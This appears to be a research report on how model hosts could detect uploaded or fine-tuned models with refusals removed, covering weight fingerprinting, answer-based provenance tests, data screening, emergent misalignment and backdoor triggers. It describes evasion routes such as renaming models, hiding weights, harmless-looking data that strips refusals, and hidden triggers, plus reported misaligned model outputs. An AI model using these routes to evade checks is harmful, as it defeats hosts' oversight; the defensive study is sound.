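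This makes the small firm's explanation more believable. Security analysts sometimes need help with material that commercial services block, and a firm without its own AI chips would have to rent them or pay a host. The case is weaker evidence that analysts need a model with its refusals removed, because Hugging Face named the standard release of GLM-5.2 and did not mention altering it. The safeguards around commercial services stopped Hugging Face's work, and the small firm could run into similar ones if its host filtered requests.

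### What the host would learn about the firm's model

If the firm uploaded its derivative to Bedrock, the import record would be short. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, published one from a test in May 2025 with a small Qwen model. Apart from identification numbers, it listed the model and job names, the bucket address, the time, the architecture, a note that the model supported instructions, and the computing capacity it needed. The firm's record would show a Llama model that needed more capacity. An ordinary Llama 3.3 fine-tune of the same size could produce the same record, except for the names, the address and the time.

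The model's name might still reveal that its refusals were removed, since an honest firm would have little reason to delete a label such as "abliterated". AWS could find models with such labels through a simple text search. But a gang could avoid detection by renaming the model and its folder before uploading, so the search would mostly find legitimate customers.

Together AI might learn more if a customer imported the model directly from Hugging Face. The model's address there would lead to a public page, where the publisher may well explain what was done to the model. A customer who preferred not to reveal this could download the files and upload them from its own machine. The host would then have to compare the weights with those of known models, or run the model and see how it answered, to learn more.

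## Identifying a model from its weights or its answers

Renaming a model doesn't change its weights, so if a gang uploads an altered model under a new name, the host could still compare its weights with those of models it knows. A simple lookup will find an exact copy, but finding a derivative takes a statistical comparison of the weights. If the host can't read the weights, it has to work from the model's answers.

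The upload checks that AWS, Together AI and Fireworks AI describe don't include such a comparison, but researchers have tested many ways to do this, mostly to help developers catch people who copy their models.

### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 algorithm produces 256 bits whatever the file's size. Identical files have identical hashes, and the chance that two different files share one is negligible. A host could keep a list of hashes for known models whose refusals have been removed and compare the hashes of each upload with it. If the small firm downloaded its Llama derivative and uploaded the same files, the host would recognize the model whatever the firm called it.

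Any change to a file defeats this check. Altering one weight slightly produces a completely different hash, and so does saving the same weights at another precision or splitting them into files of another size. A host can handle the splitting by hashing each weight matrix separately, which would also reveal partial edits. Llama 3.3 70B has 560 large matrices, seven in each of its 80 layers. If someone removed its refusals by editing two matrices in every layer, the other 400 would still match the original. A full fine-tune usually changes every matrix a little, so it would leave no matches.

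### A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning

A weight fingerprint is a measurement that changes little when someone modifies a model but differs between models with separate origins. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) describes one simple enough to work out by hand. It uses seven types of matrix. Four are for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, and three are for the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

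For each matrix *W*, the method computes

*t*(*W*) = √tr(*W*ᵀ*W*)

where *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Each diagonal entry of *W*ᵀ*W* is the sum of the squared weights in one column of *W*, so *t* is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. If *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squares are 1, 4, 4 and 16. They add up to 25, so *t* is 5.

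The next step is to take one type of matrix from every layer and list the values of *t* in order. Suppose that three tiny models with four layers each give these lists:

| Layer | Base model | Fine-tuned version | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 7.0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.1 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.8 | 9 |

The method then computes the Pearson correlation between two lists, which measures how closely their values rise and fall together. The base model's average is 7, so its values differ from the average by −2, 0, −1 and 3. The fine-tuned version also averages 7, with differences of −1.9, 0, −0.9 and 2.8. Multiplying the two models' differences layer by layer and adding the products gives 13.1. The squared differences add up to 14 for the base model and 12.26 for the fine-tuned one, so the correlation is 13.1 / √(14 × 12.26), or 0.9999. For the unrelated model, the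 same calculation gives 2 / √(14 × 6), or 0.22.

Chen and colleagues repeat this for all seven types of matrix and average the seven correlations. If the models have different numbers of layers, the researchers lengthen the shorter list by interpolating between neighboring values. The result depends on the pattern across layers, not the size of the values, so doubling every weight would not hide a match. Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix wouldn't hide one either, because the sum of the squares stays the same. The calculation takes one pass through the weights and doesn't require running the model.

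In the tests, all 20 pairs of models that shared a base scored at least 0.997. The 27 pairs from separate developers averaged 0.31, and the highest, Llama 3.1 8B against Mistral 7B, scored 0.62. The hardest cases were ten pairs from the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. These averaged 0.65, with a maximum of 0.93. Any cut-off between 0.93 and 0.997 would therefore have picked out the derivatives without error.

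The method was less reliable at distinguishing models in the same series from unrelated ones, which was the harder problem that Chen and colleagues set out to solve. Adding a very small amount of random noise to the weights cut the score for two sizes of Gemma from 0.62 to 0.03, and the score for Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral from 0.87 to 0.43, even though Chen and colleagues write that the method preserves such differences under noise. The very high scores of true derivatives hardly changed. A host looking for derivatives needs only those scores and can ignore weaker similarities.

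Compression made almost no difference to the scores. Chen and colleagues quantized one model, storing each weight in 8 bits and then in 4, and in another test they set the smallest 10% to 30% of the weights to zero. They also merged two models, which was an easy test because both were derived from the same base. Every score stayed at 0.999 or above.

Scores this close to 1 can't show how much someone changed the model. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second measurement, which compares the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly. This second score fell from 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 examples to 0.889 after 52,000. But compressing a model to 4 bits, with no training, lowered it to 0.357, so a low score can come from heavy retraining or from ordinary compression.

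None of the 20 derivatives had its refusals removed. The firm's model would presumably still match Llama, because official chat versions involve much more training and scored 0.997 or higher against their base models.

### How other weight tests compare

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares its method, MDIR, with four others on LeaFBench, a benchmark for this problem. The table shows the share of derived models that each method caught with its cut-off set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs.

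| Method | What it compares | Derivatives caught |
|---|---|---|
| **MDIR** | How the models' token embeddings line up | 100% |
| **PDF** | How widely the weights vary in each layer | 99.2% |
| **HuRef** | The weights themselves, or combinations of them | 94.3% |
| **REEF** | Internal activity while the models read the same text | 63.4% |
| **Gradient** | The changes that further training would make | 37.4% |

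PDF closely resembles the method worked through above. It correlates lists of standard deviations, one for each layer. Its 99.2% result is probably the best available guide to how Chen and colleagues' score would perform at the same false-alarm rate.

AWM, which is not in the table, first works out which layers of two models correspond and then compares their attention matrices. When Chen and colleagues ran it on their own pairs, derivatives scored at least 0.997 and models from separate developers scored less than 0.01, an even wider gap than their own method produced. Models from the same series scored below 0.1, except for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, which scored 0.67. That score might mean that Mixtral inherited some of Mistral's weights, in which case the researchers mislabeled the pair.

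HuRef has two versions. The first treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. The second combines weight matrices so that any reordering of the model's neurons cancels out. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that the first version caught 91.7% of derivatives, with no false alarms among 588 unrelated pairs, and the second caught 93.9%, with none among 672. Both did worse when a model had gone through extensive further training, and worse still after structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or layers instead of zeroing individual weights. After that pruning, the first version found almost no similarity, and the second never scored above 0.58.

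Methods that compare internal activity have the opposite problem. Tang and colleagues tested three of them, including REEF, with a cut-off of 0.5. All three identified every derivative but also flagged between 71% and 100% of the unrelated pairs. Part of the cause was a flaw in the similarity measure. When they applied it to two sets of random numbers, of about the size that REEF uses, it returned 0.976 out of 1. Correcting the flaw lowered this to 0.001, but seven unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. Models trained on similar text apparently come to represent it in similar ways, whoever trained them. A higher cut-off would flag fewer unrelated pairs, but REEF's 63.4% in the table suggests that many derivatives would then be missed.

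Tang and colleagues' alternative, TrFP, measures how far each layer moves a model's internal representation of a text, then compares the pattern of movements between models. It made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, and it worked on models that had undergone structured pruning. The host has to run the model on 200 private prompts, which takes more work than reading the files.

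Other methods use singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly the stretching is spread across those directions in one matrix per layer, then averages the results into eight numbers for the whole model. Nine ordinary derivatives scored at least 0.97, and six others, mostly pruned, compressed or distilled models, scored at least 0.91. None of the 14 unrelated pairs scored above 0.23.

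Because the score compares only eight numbers, chance matches are common enough to matter. The score is a squared correlation, and for two random lists of eight numbers it would exceed 0.91 about 2.4 times in 10,000. If a host compared each upload with 100 known models, roughly one upload in 40 would match at least one of them by chance. The rate is probably higher for real models, because their values tend to change gradually from layer to layer.

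*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) shows how a host could search a list of known base models for the source of an upload. The method summarizes the distribution of each matrix's squared singular values in one number, compares the resulting patterns, and assigns the upload to the base with the highest score. It assigns a base even to a model trained from scratch, so a host would need to add a minimum score below which it treats the model's origin as unknown.

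MDIR estimates how likely a match is to arise by chance, so it doesn't need a minimum score chosen by trial and error. Every language model has an embedding matrix, which holds a row of *n* numbers for each token. For the tokens two models share, MDIR finds the rotation that best lines up one model's rows with the other's. This rotation is close to zero if one model descends from the other, because their rows already nearly agree, and random if the models started from different random weights.

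The test statistic, *c*, is the trace of the rotation matrix. With no rotation, *c* equals *n*, which is often in the thousands. For a random rotation, it is usually within two or three of zero. Because someone could have shuffled the *n* positions in each row, MDIR also looks for the reordering that gives the best match, and it multiplies the probability by the number of possible orderings, *n*!, to compensate:

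*p* ≈ *n*! × *e*^(−*c*²/2)

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on a small Qwen model with *n* = 896. They discarded its embeddings, replaced its tokenizer and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5 and the test found nothing, because *c* must exceed about 102 to outweigh the factor of 896! in the *p*-value. After 12 billion tokens, *c* had risen to 325.9, which gives a *p*-value of about 10^−20,806.

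The method also worked on pruned models and on models that developers had built by enlarging a smaller one. For SOLAR 10.7B, it showed that the developers had stacked the last 24 layers of Mistral 7B on top of the first 24. A host could use the method to learn that an upload and a known derivative are related, but not whether one came from the other or both came from the same base. The method also counts two models as related if their developers trained them separately from the same random starting weights.

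### Testing the answers

When a customer packages a model in a container or encrypts its weights, the host may still be able to send the model prompts, if the contract allows this. Outsiders, such as a developer who suspects that an online service is running its model, can usually send prompts but not examine the weights.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model derives from a candidate parent, using the fact that a fine-tuned model often continues a text with the same word as its parent. They send both models many short random prompts, leaving out any with an obvious continuation, and count how often the next token agrees. Any two models sometimes agree, so they also measure how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of unrelated control models. They conclude that the suspect is a derivative only if it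 agrees significantly more often with the candidate parent than with any control.

Suppose an upload agrees with Llama on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. In a standard test of two proportions, the difference is 6.3 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion times. If the upload agreed with Llama on only 500, the difference would be 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

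Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on over 600 models from Hugging Face. It found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a 70-billion-parameter upload. Results also depend on the controls. If a host tested a medical model using only general-purpose models as controls, two medical models trained on similar textbooks might look as if one were derived from the other.

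*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a method that replaces random prompts with constructed ones. Each prompt asks for a random word and ends with a string of tokens that an algorithm has adjusted until the base model is slightly more likely to choose one particular word over another. This preference is arbitrary, so an unrelated model would share it only by chance. The method uses about 300 such prompts, and a suspect model that reproduces enough of the base model's preferences counts as a derivative. The researchers set the threshold using the scores of models they know to be unrelated.

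Hu and colleagues collected 463 models with further training and 230 quantized ones, derived from five base models. LLMPrint identified between 87.5% and 96.7% of the derivatives, depending on the base and the type of change, when it had access to the probabilities that a suspect model gave to each word. It identified between 81.2% and 98.4% from the generated text alone. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5% and was zero in most of the tests. The derivatives it missed had usually lost much of their general ability.

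A host that runs the serving software can normally see the model's output probabilities. With them, checking a suspected model takes about 14 seconds. With text alone, the check takes 30,000 requests and about 28 minutes. Preparing the prompts for one 8-billion-parameter base model took about 60 hours on a single GPU, but this only has to be done once.

The newest of the three methods uses multiple-choice questions. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) start with 3,000 exam questions and pick 40 for which the source model chooses the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options. They discard questions where an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. Derivatives usually inherit these errors. In one example, the official chat version of Qwen2.5 7B repeated 39 of its base model's 40 wrong answers, while a model from another Qwen generation repeated ten.

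Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it identified 87.8% of the related pairs. They also ran the two older methods on the same pairs. Nikolić and colleagues' method identified 19.4% and LLMPrint identified 7.1%, far worse results than the original papers report.

Much of the difference came from chat templates. Zhang and colleagues fingerprinted base models with plain text but questioned many of the suspect models through a chat template, as an outsider would have to. The template changed how the suspect models began their answers, which is what the older methods measure. With plain text throughout, Nikolić and colleagues' method ranked related pairs above unrelated ones 98.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% for Stemma. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Stemma still did better, catching 89.8% of related pairs, compared with 81.6% for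 the best older method.

A host that controls the serving software is in a better position than an outsider because it can skip the template and send plain text. The low scores in the Stemma study mostly apply to people who can't do that.

Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that nobody has adjusted the suspect model to avoid detection. Stemma takes its questions from a public exam, so a customer who knew this could train a model to answer them differently. Zhang et al. suggest using private questions and warn against basing enforcement on a match alone.

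### Why most alarms could be wrong

Even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a host receives 10,000 uploads, of which 50 descend from a model on its list, and uses a test that catches 98% of derivatives with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will catch 49 of the 50, but it will also flag 1% of the other 9,950 uploads, or about 100. About two-thirds of the 149 flagged models will therefore be false alarms, and the host will wrongly suspect the customers who uploaded them.

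| False-alarm rate | Derivatives caught | False alarms | Share of flagged models that are derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | about 100 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 49 | about 10 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 49 | about 1 | 98% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a match might justify a closer look at the model, but suspending every matched customer would mostly punish innocent ones. Lowering the rate to 0.01% would make stronger action more reasonable, because about one match in 50 would be wrong.

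The share of positive verdicts that are correct depends on how common derivatives are among the models tested. Nikolić and colleagues found that 90% to 95% of positive verdicts were correct, but derivatives made up 383 of the 531 models in the larger of their two benchmarks. If only one upload in 200 were a derivative, the share would be much lower.

If the 1% error rate applies to each comparison, a longer list of models produces more false matches. With 20 models on the list, and assuming independent errors, an unrelated upload has an 18% chance of matching at least one. The host would then flag about 1,800 unrelated uploads.

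A false-alarm rate as low as 0.01% is also hard to demonstrate. TrFP produced no false alarms in 672 comparisons. By a standard rule of thumb, zero errors in *N* independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*N*, or 0.45% here. At that rate, the host would get about 44 false alarms, nearly as many as its correct matches. Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take around 30,000 error-free comparisons, and more if the same few models recurred, as they do in these benchmarks.

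MDIR offers a way around this because its *p*-values come from theory instead of from counting errors. Zhang and Goldstein found that they could set the cut-off anywhere from 0.001 down to 10^−125,105 without changing any verdict on LeaFBench, so a host could require a *p*-value below one in ten billion without losing accuracy on that benchmark. The *p*-values rely on the assumption that unrelated models line up at random. Zhang and Goldstein tested this assumption by training four small models from two random starting points on two sets of data. They found no significant match between models with different starting points, even when the models were trained on the same text.

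The answer-based tests with the best published catch rates either have false-alarm rates of around 1% or were run on too few comparisons to show a much lower rate. A host that can read the weights therefore has good reason to prefer weight-based tests.

### What a host still can't tell

All of these tests compare the upload with a reference. For open-weight models, the host can download a copy. For weights stolen from a developer that keeps them secret, the host would have no reference unless the developer supplied one. The developer could do this without handing over the model. For example, Chen and colleagues' fingerprint of an 80-layer model is 560 numbers, from which nobody could rebuild the weights. MDIR would be harder to use this way because it requires the embedding matrix itself.

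Distillation can hide where a model's abilities came from. A developer distills a model by training another one, the student, to imitate its answers, so the student can pick up its behavior without any of its weights. DeepSeek trained a Llama model to imitate R1, and a weight test would identify that model only as Llama. Chen and colleagues included a similar model in their robustness tests, and its score of 0.999 came from a comparison with the Qwen model that DeepSeek started from, not with R1. A host that checked weights for a match to R1 would miss both models.

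Confidential computing can hide the weights from the host. The processor encrypts a running program's memory and gives the customer a signed report of which software it has started. The customer releases the key to its weights only after checking the report. The host stores files that it can't decrypt, and it can't identify the model by hashing them because the same model encrypted with a new key produces a different file.

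In principle, a customer could agree to run a fingerprinting program inside the protected machine and let it report only the result. The host could also test the model's answers if it had access to the endpoint. If a customer renting a machine refuses both, the host can't use either method. In managed services such as Bedrock, the host's own software has to decrypt the weights to run them, and it could compute a fingerprint then without any employee seeing the model.

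A match identifies a model's ancestry, which matters for some licensing questions, such as whether the model descends from Falcon 180B, whose license restricts hosting services. But ancestry is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. Bedrock's import service is built for models such as Llama derivatives, so a host that flagged every descendant of Llama 3.3 would flag many harmless models. With an adapter, the host already knows the ancestry because it supplies the base model, but it still doesn't know what the adapter does.

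Comparing uploads with a particular derivative whose refusals have been removed wouldn't solve this. Two models with the same base have nearly identical fingerprints, and MDIR can't distinguish a model's base from another model derived from that base. If the small firm altered its copy enough to defeat a hash check, the host could still learn that the model came from Llama 3.3, but it would get the same result for a fine-tune that writes recipes. To tell the two apart, the host would have to send them the kinds of request that Meta trained Llama to refuse.

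## Screening fine-tuning jobs and testing uploaded models

OpenAI and Microsoft already test models that customers fine-tune on their services, and they block those that give too many harmful answers. Because they run the fine-tuning, they can also inspect the training data. A host that receives finished weights can't see how the customer made them, but it could run many of the same tests.

### What the host sees

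In the most common kind of hosted fine-tuning, the customer chooses a base model and uploads a file of prompts, each with the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The host has the complete file before training begins, and has both the base model and the fine-tuned model afterwards.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of example answers. The grader is a program or another AI model that scores the answers the model produces. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, the model produces many answers and training favors the ones that score highest. The host needs to check the grader as well as the prompts, because the same prompts could teach a model to refuse or to comply, depending on which answers the grader rewards.

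Some services leave more of the work to the customer. Customers of Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service, write their own training loop and loss function (the formula that training tries to minimize), while the company's machines do the heavy computation, according to VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here*. The company would receive the data in batches during the job, so it would have no complete file to screen beforehand. If the customer calculates rewards on its own computer, the company may never see the grader.

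### Checks on data, base models and results

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automated check of training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before fine-tuning begins. If the check finds anything above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the thresholds. The document dates from when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models Microsoft's customers could fine-tune.

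This check can block legitimate work. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a classifier that needed to train on violent examples the check had rejected. Microsoft had already allowed Ayala's organization to change the filters on its deployed models, but that permission did not cover training.

OpenAI also screens training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected clean data as an "unsafe training file" without explaining why. Together AI documents a much simpler check. By default, its software looks for formatting errors, such as the wrong text encoding, on the customer's computer before sending the file.

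A host can also limit which models customers may fine-tune. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed only older models: the GPT-4.1 family, a version of GPT-4o for images, and o4-mini. OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and active existing customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

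Microsoft (2026) announced in May that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was generally available but "gated", which presumably means that customers need approval. After its Ignite conference in November 2025, Microsoft had reported that it was already offering fine-tuning of several open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Together AI went much further, announcing in a post on Hugging Face that customers could fine-tune models from Hugging Face's entire public library, which includes derivatives that have already lost their refusals.

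After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors, and advice on committing illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and scores its answers in the same four categories as the training data. According to its data-privacy documentation, Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable".

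Microsoft's four categories don't include malware or fraud, so a model that writes ransomware on request could pass the test as Microsoft describes it. OpenAI's category for illegal acts presumably covers ransomware.

These tests can also give inconsistent results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that one model had passed and a second, trained later on the same data with the same settings, had failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

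AWS describes classifiers that check traffic for customized versions of Amazon's Nova models on SageMaker once the models are in use.

Finally, a host can decide whether customers may download the new weights. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) explains that customers can use OpenAI's fine-tuned models only through OpenAI's service, while Together AI's customers can download their adapters and run them anywhere. Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model* presents downloading as an alternative to renting an endpoint. Thinking Machines Lab may let customers download modified versions of certain open-weight models, but not of its own models unless it agrees in writing.

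Control over downloads matters most when the base model's weights are secret, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Google's Gemini models. If the weights never leave the developer's computers, the developer can shut down a harmful fine-tuned version. Once a customer has downloaded a model, the host can close the customer's account but can't stop the model from running elsewhere. Refusing the download achieves less when the base model is open-weight, because the customer could repeat the training on rented machines.

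### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Harmless data can also produce harmful models, so screening the data is not enough. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 themselves. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use forbidden by OpenAI's and Meta's policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

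The table shows the share, before and after training, of answers that received the worst score. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpaca** | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| **Dolly** | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| **100 openly harmful examples** | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The starting rates differ partly because each data set came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where the rates rose most easily, and Microsoft's list includes none of them.

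The screening tools of 2023 also missed much of the harmful data. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests and 21 of the answers, and the company's checks on fine-tuning jobs stopped none of the training. However, when Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a detailed rubric, it assigned all 100 examples the worst score. A modern screen would probably do better than the 2023 tools, but Alpaca should still pass any screen for harmful content because the dataset is benign.

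Both models are old, but researchers have since found the same problem in others. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safeguards of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), audio models fine-tuned on selected harmless recordings complied with up to 87% of harmful requests, compared with under 10% before.

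*DataShield* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models still recognize harmful prompts but are more willing to comply with requests of every kind. The audio study likewise found that training suppressed refusal but left the ability to detect harmful requests intact. This may be because a dataset like Alpaca consists almost entirely of requests that the assistant carries out.

A host that runs the training can try to counteract this. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scored answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. *DataShield* filters out the harmless examples that most damage a model's safety, and *RefusalGuard* changes the training method to protect refusals. Any of these could help a customer who wants a safe model, but people who know how a host screens data can design training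 sets that look harmless and still remove a model's refusals.

### When a narrow flaw spreads

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that has nothing to do with the training task. Researchers first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

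Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same flawed code apparently didn't either when the user had asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself.

Their misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test could miss the problem. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment and compliance with harmful requests therefore need separate tests.

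The most useful follow-up for a host is *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether adding harmless data solves the problem. The researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, trained GPT-4o on each mixture and asked the standard questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, less than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. They then repeated the questions but asked for the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the training data. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%.

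Cues unrelated to code also worked. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing something poisonous. The model behaved well on ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Further training on up to 10,000 good conversations didn't reliably fix models trained on insecure code, which could pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt contained a coding cue.

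The small firm could have this problem if it fine-tuned a model on exploits its analysts had requested. Those exploits would resemble the teaching data, which Betley and colleagues had found harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that data and found significant misalignment when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. The firm's model might therefore pass a host's general test but behave badly on security work.

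Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. For instance, misaligned models' apparent recovery after a few good examples depended largely on the length of the answers. A host that found misalignment in a customer's model would still have a reason to investigate, but it couldn't reliably predict from the training data which models would be affected.

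### How a host could test an uploaded model

To run a refusal test, the host loads the model, sends it several hundred harmful requests and has another model judge the answers. Counting harmful answers is better than counting missing refusals, because a model that a customer has trained to sort support tickets might respond to a request for malware with the word "billing", which is harmless but not a refusal. The host also has to choose the system prompt and chat template carefully, since either can change the result.

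The host might also need the customer's permission to test an uploaded model. Thinking Machines Lab's terms, for example, allow it to operate a customer's model only as needed to provide its service and comply with the law. The terms separately allow monitoring for "trust and safety purposes", which might cover testing, but they don't mention testing.

If a model gives harmful answers to most of the requests, its safeguards don't work, but the test doesn't show why. Someone may have removed them deliberately, harmless training may have weakened them, or the model may be a pretrained one that was never taught to refuse. A very high rate of harmful answers suggests deliberate removal but doesn't prove it. In the table above, the rate was between 12% and 32% after training on harmless data and 80% or more after training on the harmful examples, but the audio models reached 87% after training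 on harmless recordings.

A capability test measures a model's knowledge or abilities. Microsoft's public model leaderboard uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Microsoft treats a higher score as a sign of more dangerous knowledge. The test takes little compute because each answer is a single letter, and a model is unlikely to refuse. But someone who can pick the right answer about a laboratory technique can't necessarily carry it out, and a model that can answer questions about software flaws can't necessarily exploit them.

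A model can also score badly because someone has trained it to or because fine-tuning has damaged it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that the model is safe than a high score is that it has the knowledge being tested.

The third test compares the upload with its base model, which the host can identify from the weights if the customer doesn't name it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to do this. It has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the base model shows a behavior at rate *r* and the fine-tuned model at rate *r*′, the shift is

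Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the fine-tuned model always misbehaves. If the base model deceived users in 10% of answers and the upload in 55%, the shift would be 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets known to cause misalignment. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. Llama 3.3 70B, the base of the small firm's model, had the second-largest average shift, at 0.306. Its shift was much larger for deception (0.446) than for help with the weapons above (0.080). They trained each combination of model and data set only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

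The older test for emergent misalignment uses eight questions to produce one overall rate. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behavior. Models fine-tuned on the insecure code data averaged zero on the eight questions, while discrimination shifted by 0.18. A host that relied only on the overall rate could miss this change.

A comparison also helps the host avoid blaming the customer for faults in the base model. The comparison must account for lost ability, though, because a model that has become worse at everything may give false answers without any change in its willingness to deceive. EMERGE therefore measures general ability separately and flags models that lose more than five percentage points. Ministral 3 14B lost 6.7 points, so its high score may partly reflect this loss.

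None of these tests can rule out hidden behavior. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a model may seem harmless until it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows. Qi and colleagues built such a model from GPT-3.5 Turbo. On requests without the trigger, 4.2% of its answers received the worst score, close to the original model's 1.8%, but the share rose to 63.3% when the trigger was included.

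More prompts of the same kind wouldn't solve this. If a model gave no harmful answers to 1,000 requests, the rule of thumb for zero errors would put its true rate of harmful answers below about 0.3%, but only for requests similar to those tested. The fishing-trip model shows that the trigger can be an everyday topic nobody thought to test.

### What testing would cost

A basic refusal test is cheap. In a typical example, the host might send 1,000 prompts averaging 100 tokens, and the model might write 500 tokens in reply to each. Prices vary widely, but at an illustrative $1 per million tokens, reading the prompts would cost 10 cents and generating the answers 50 cents. A judge that reads each prompt and answer along with a 400-token rubric would process a million tokens, adding $1. The total would be $1.60, or $16 at ten times the price.

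The test would also be quick. If the host's hardware generated 1,000 tokens a second across all requests, the model would finish answering in a little over eight minutes, about as long as a Bedrock import takes. A host with 10,000 uploads a year could test them all for about $16,000 at the lower price, plus the cost of loading the models and paying staff to review the failures.

EMERGE would cost more because Domingues and colleagues sample up to ten answers per item and use two judges. Under the same assumptions, the answers would total about 16 million tokens and the judges would read 64 million, so testing one upload would cost roughly $80. The host could reuse its results for common base models.

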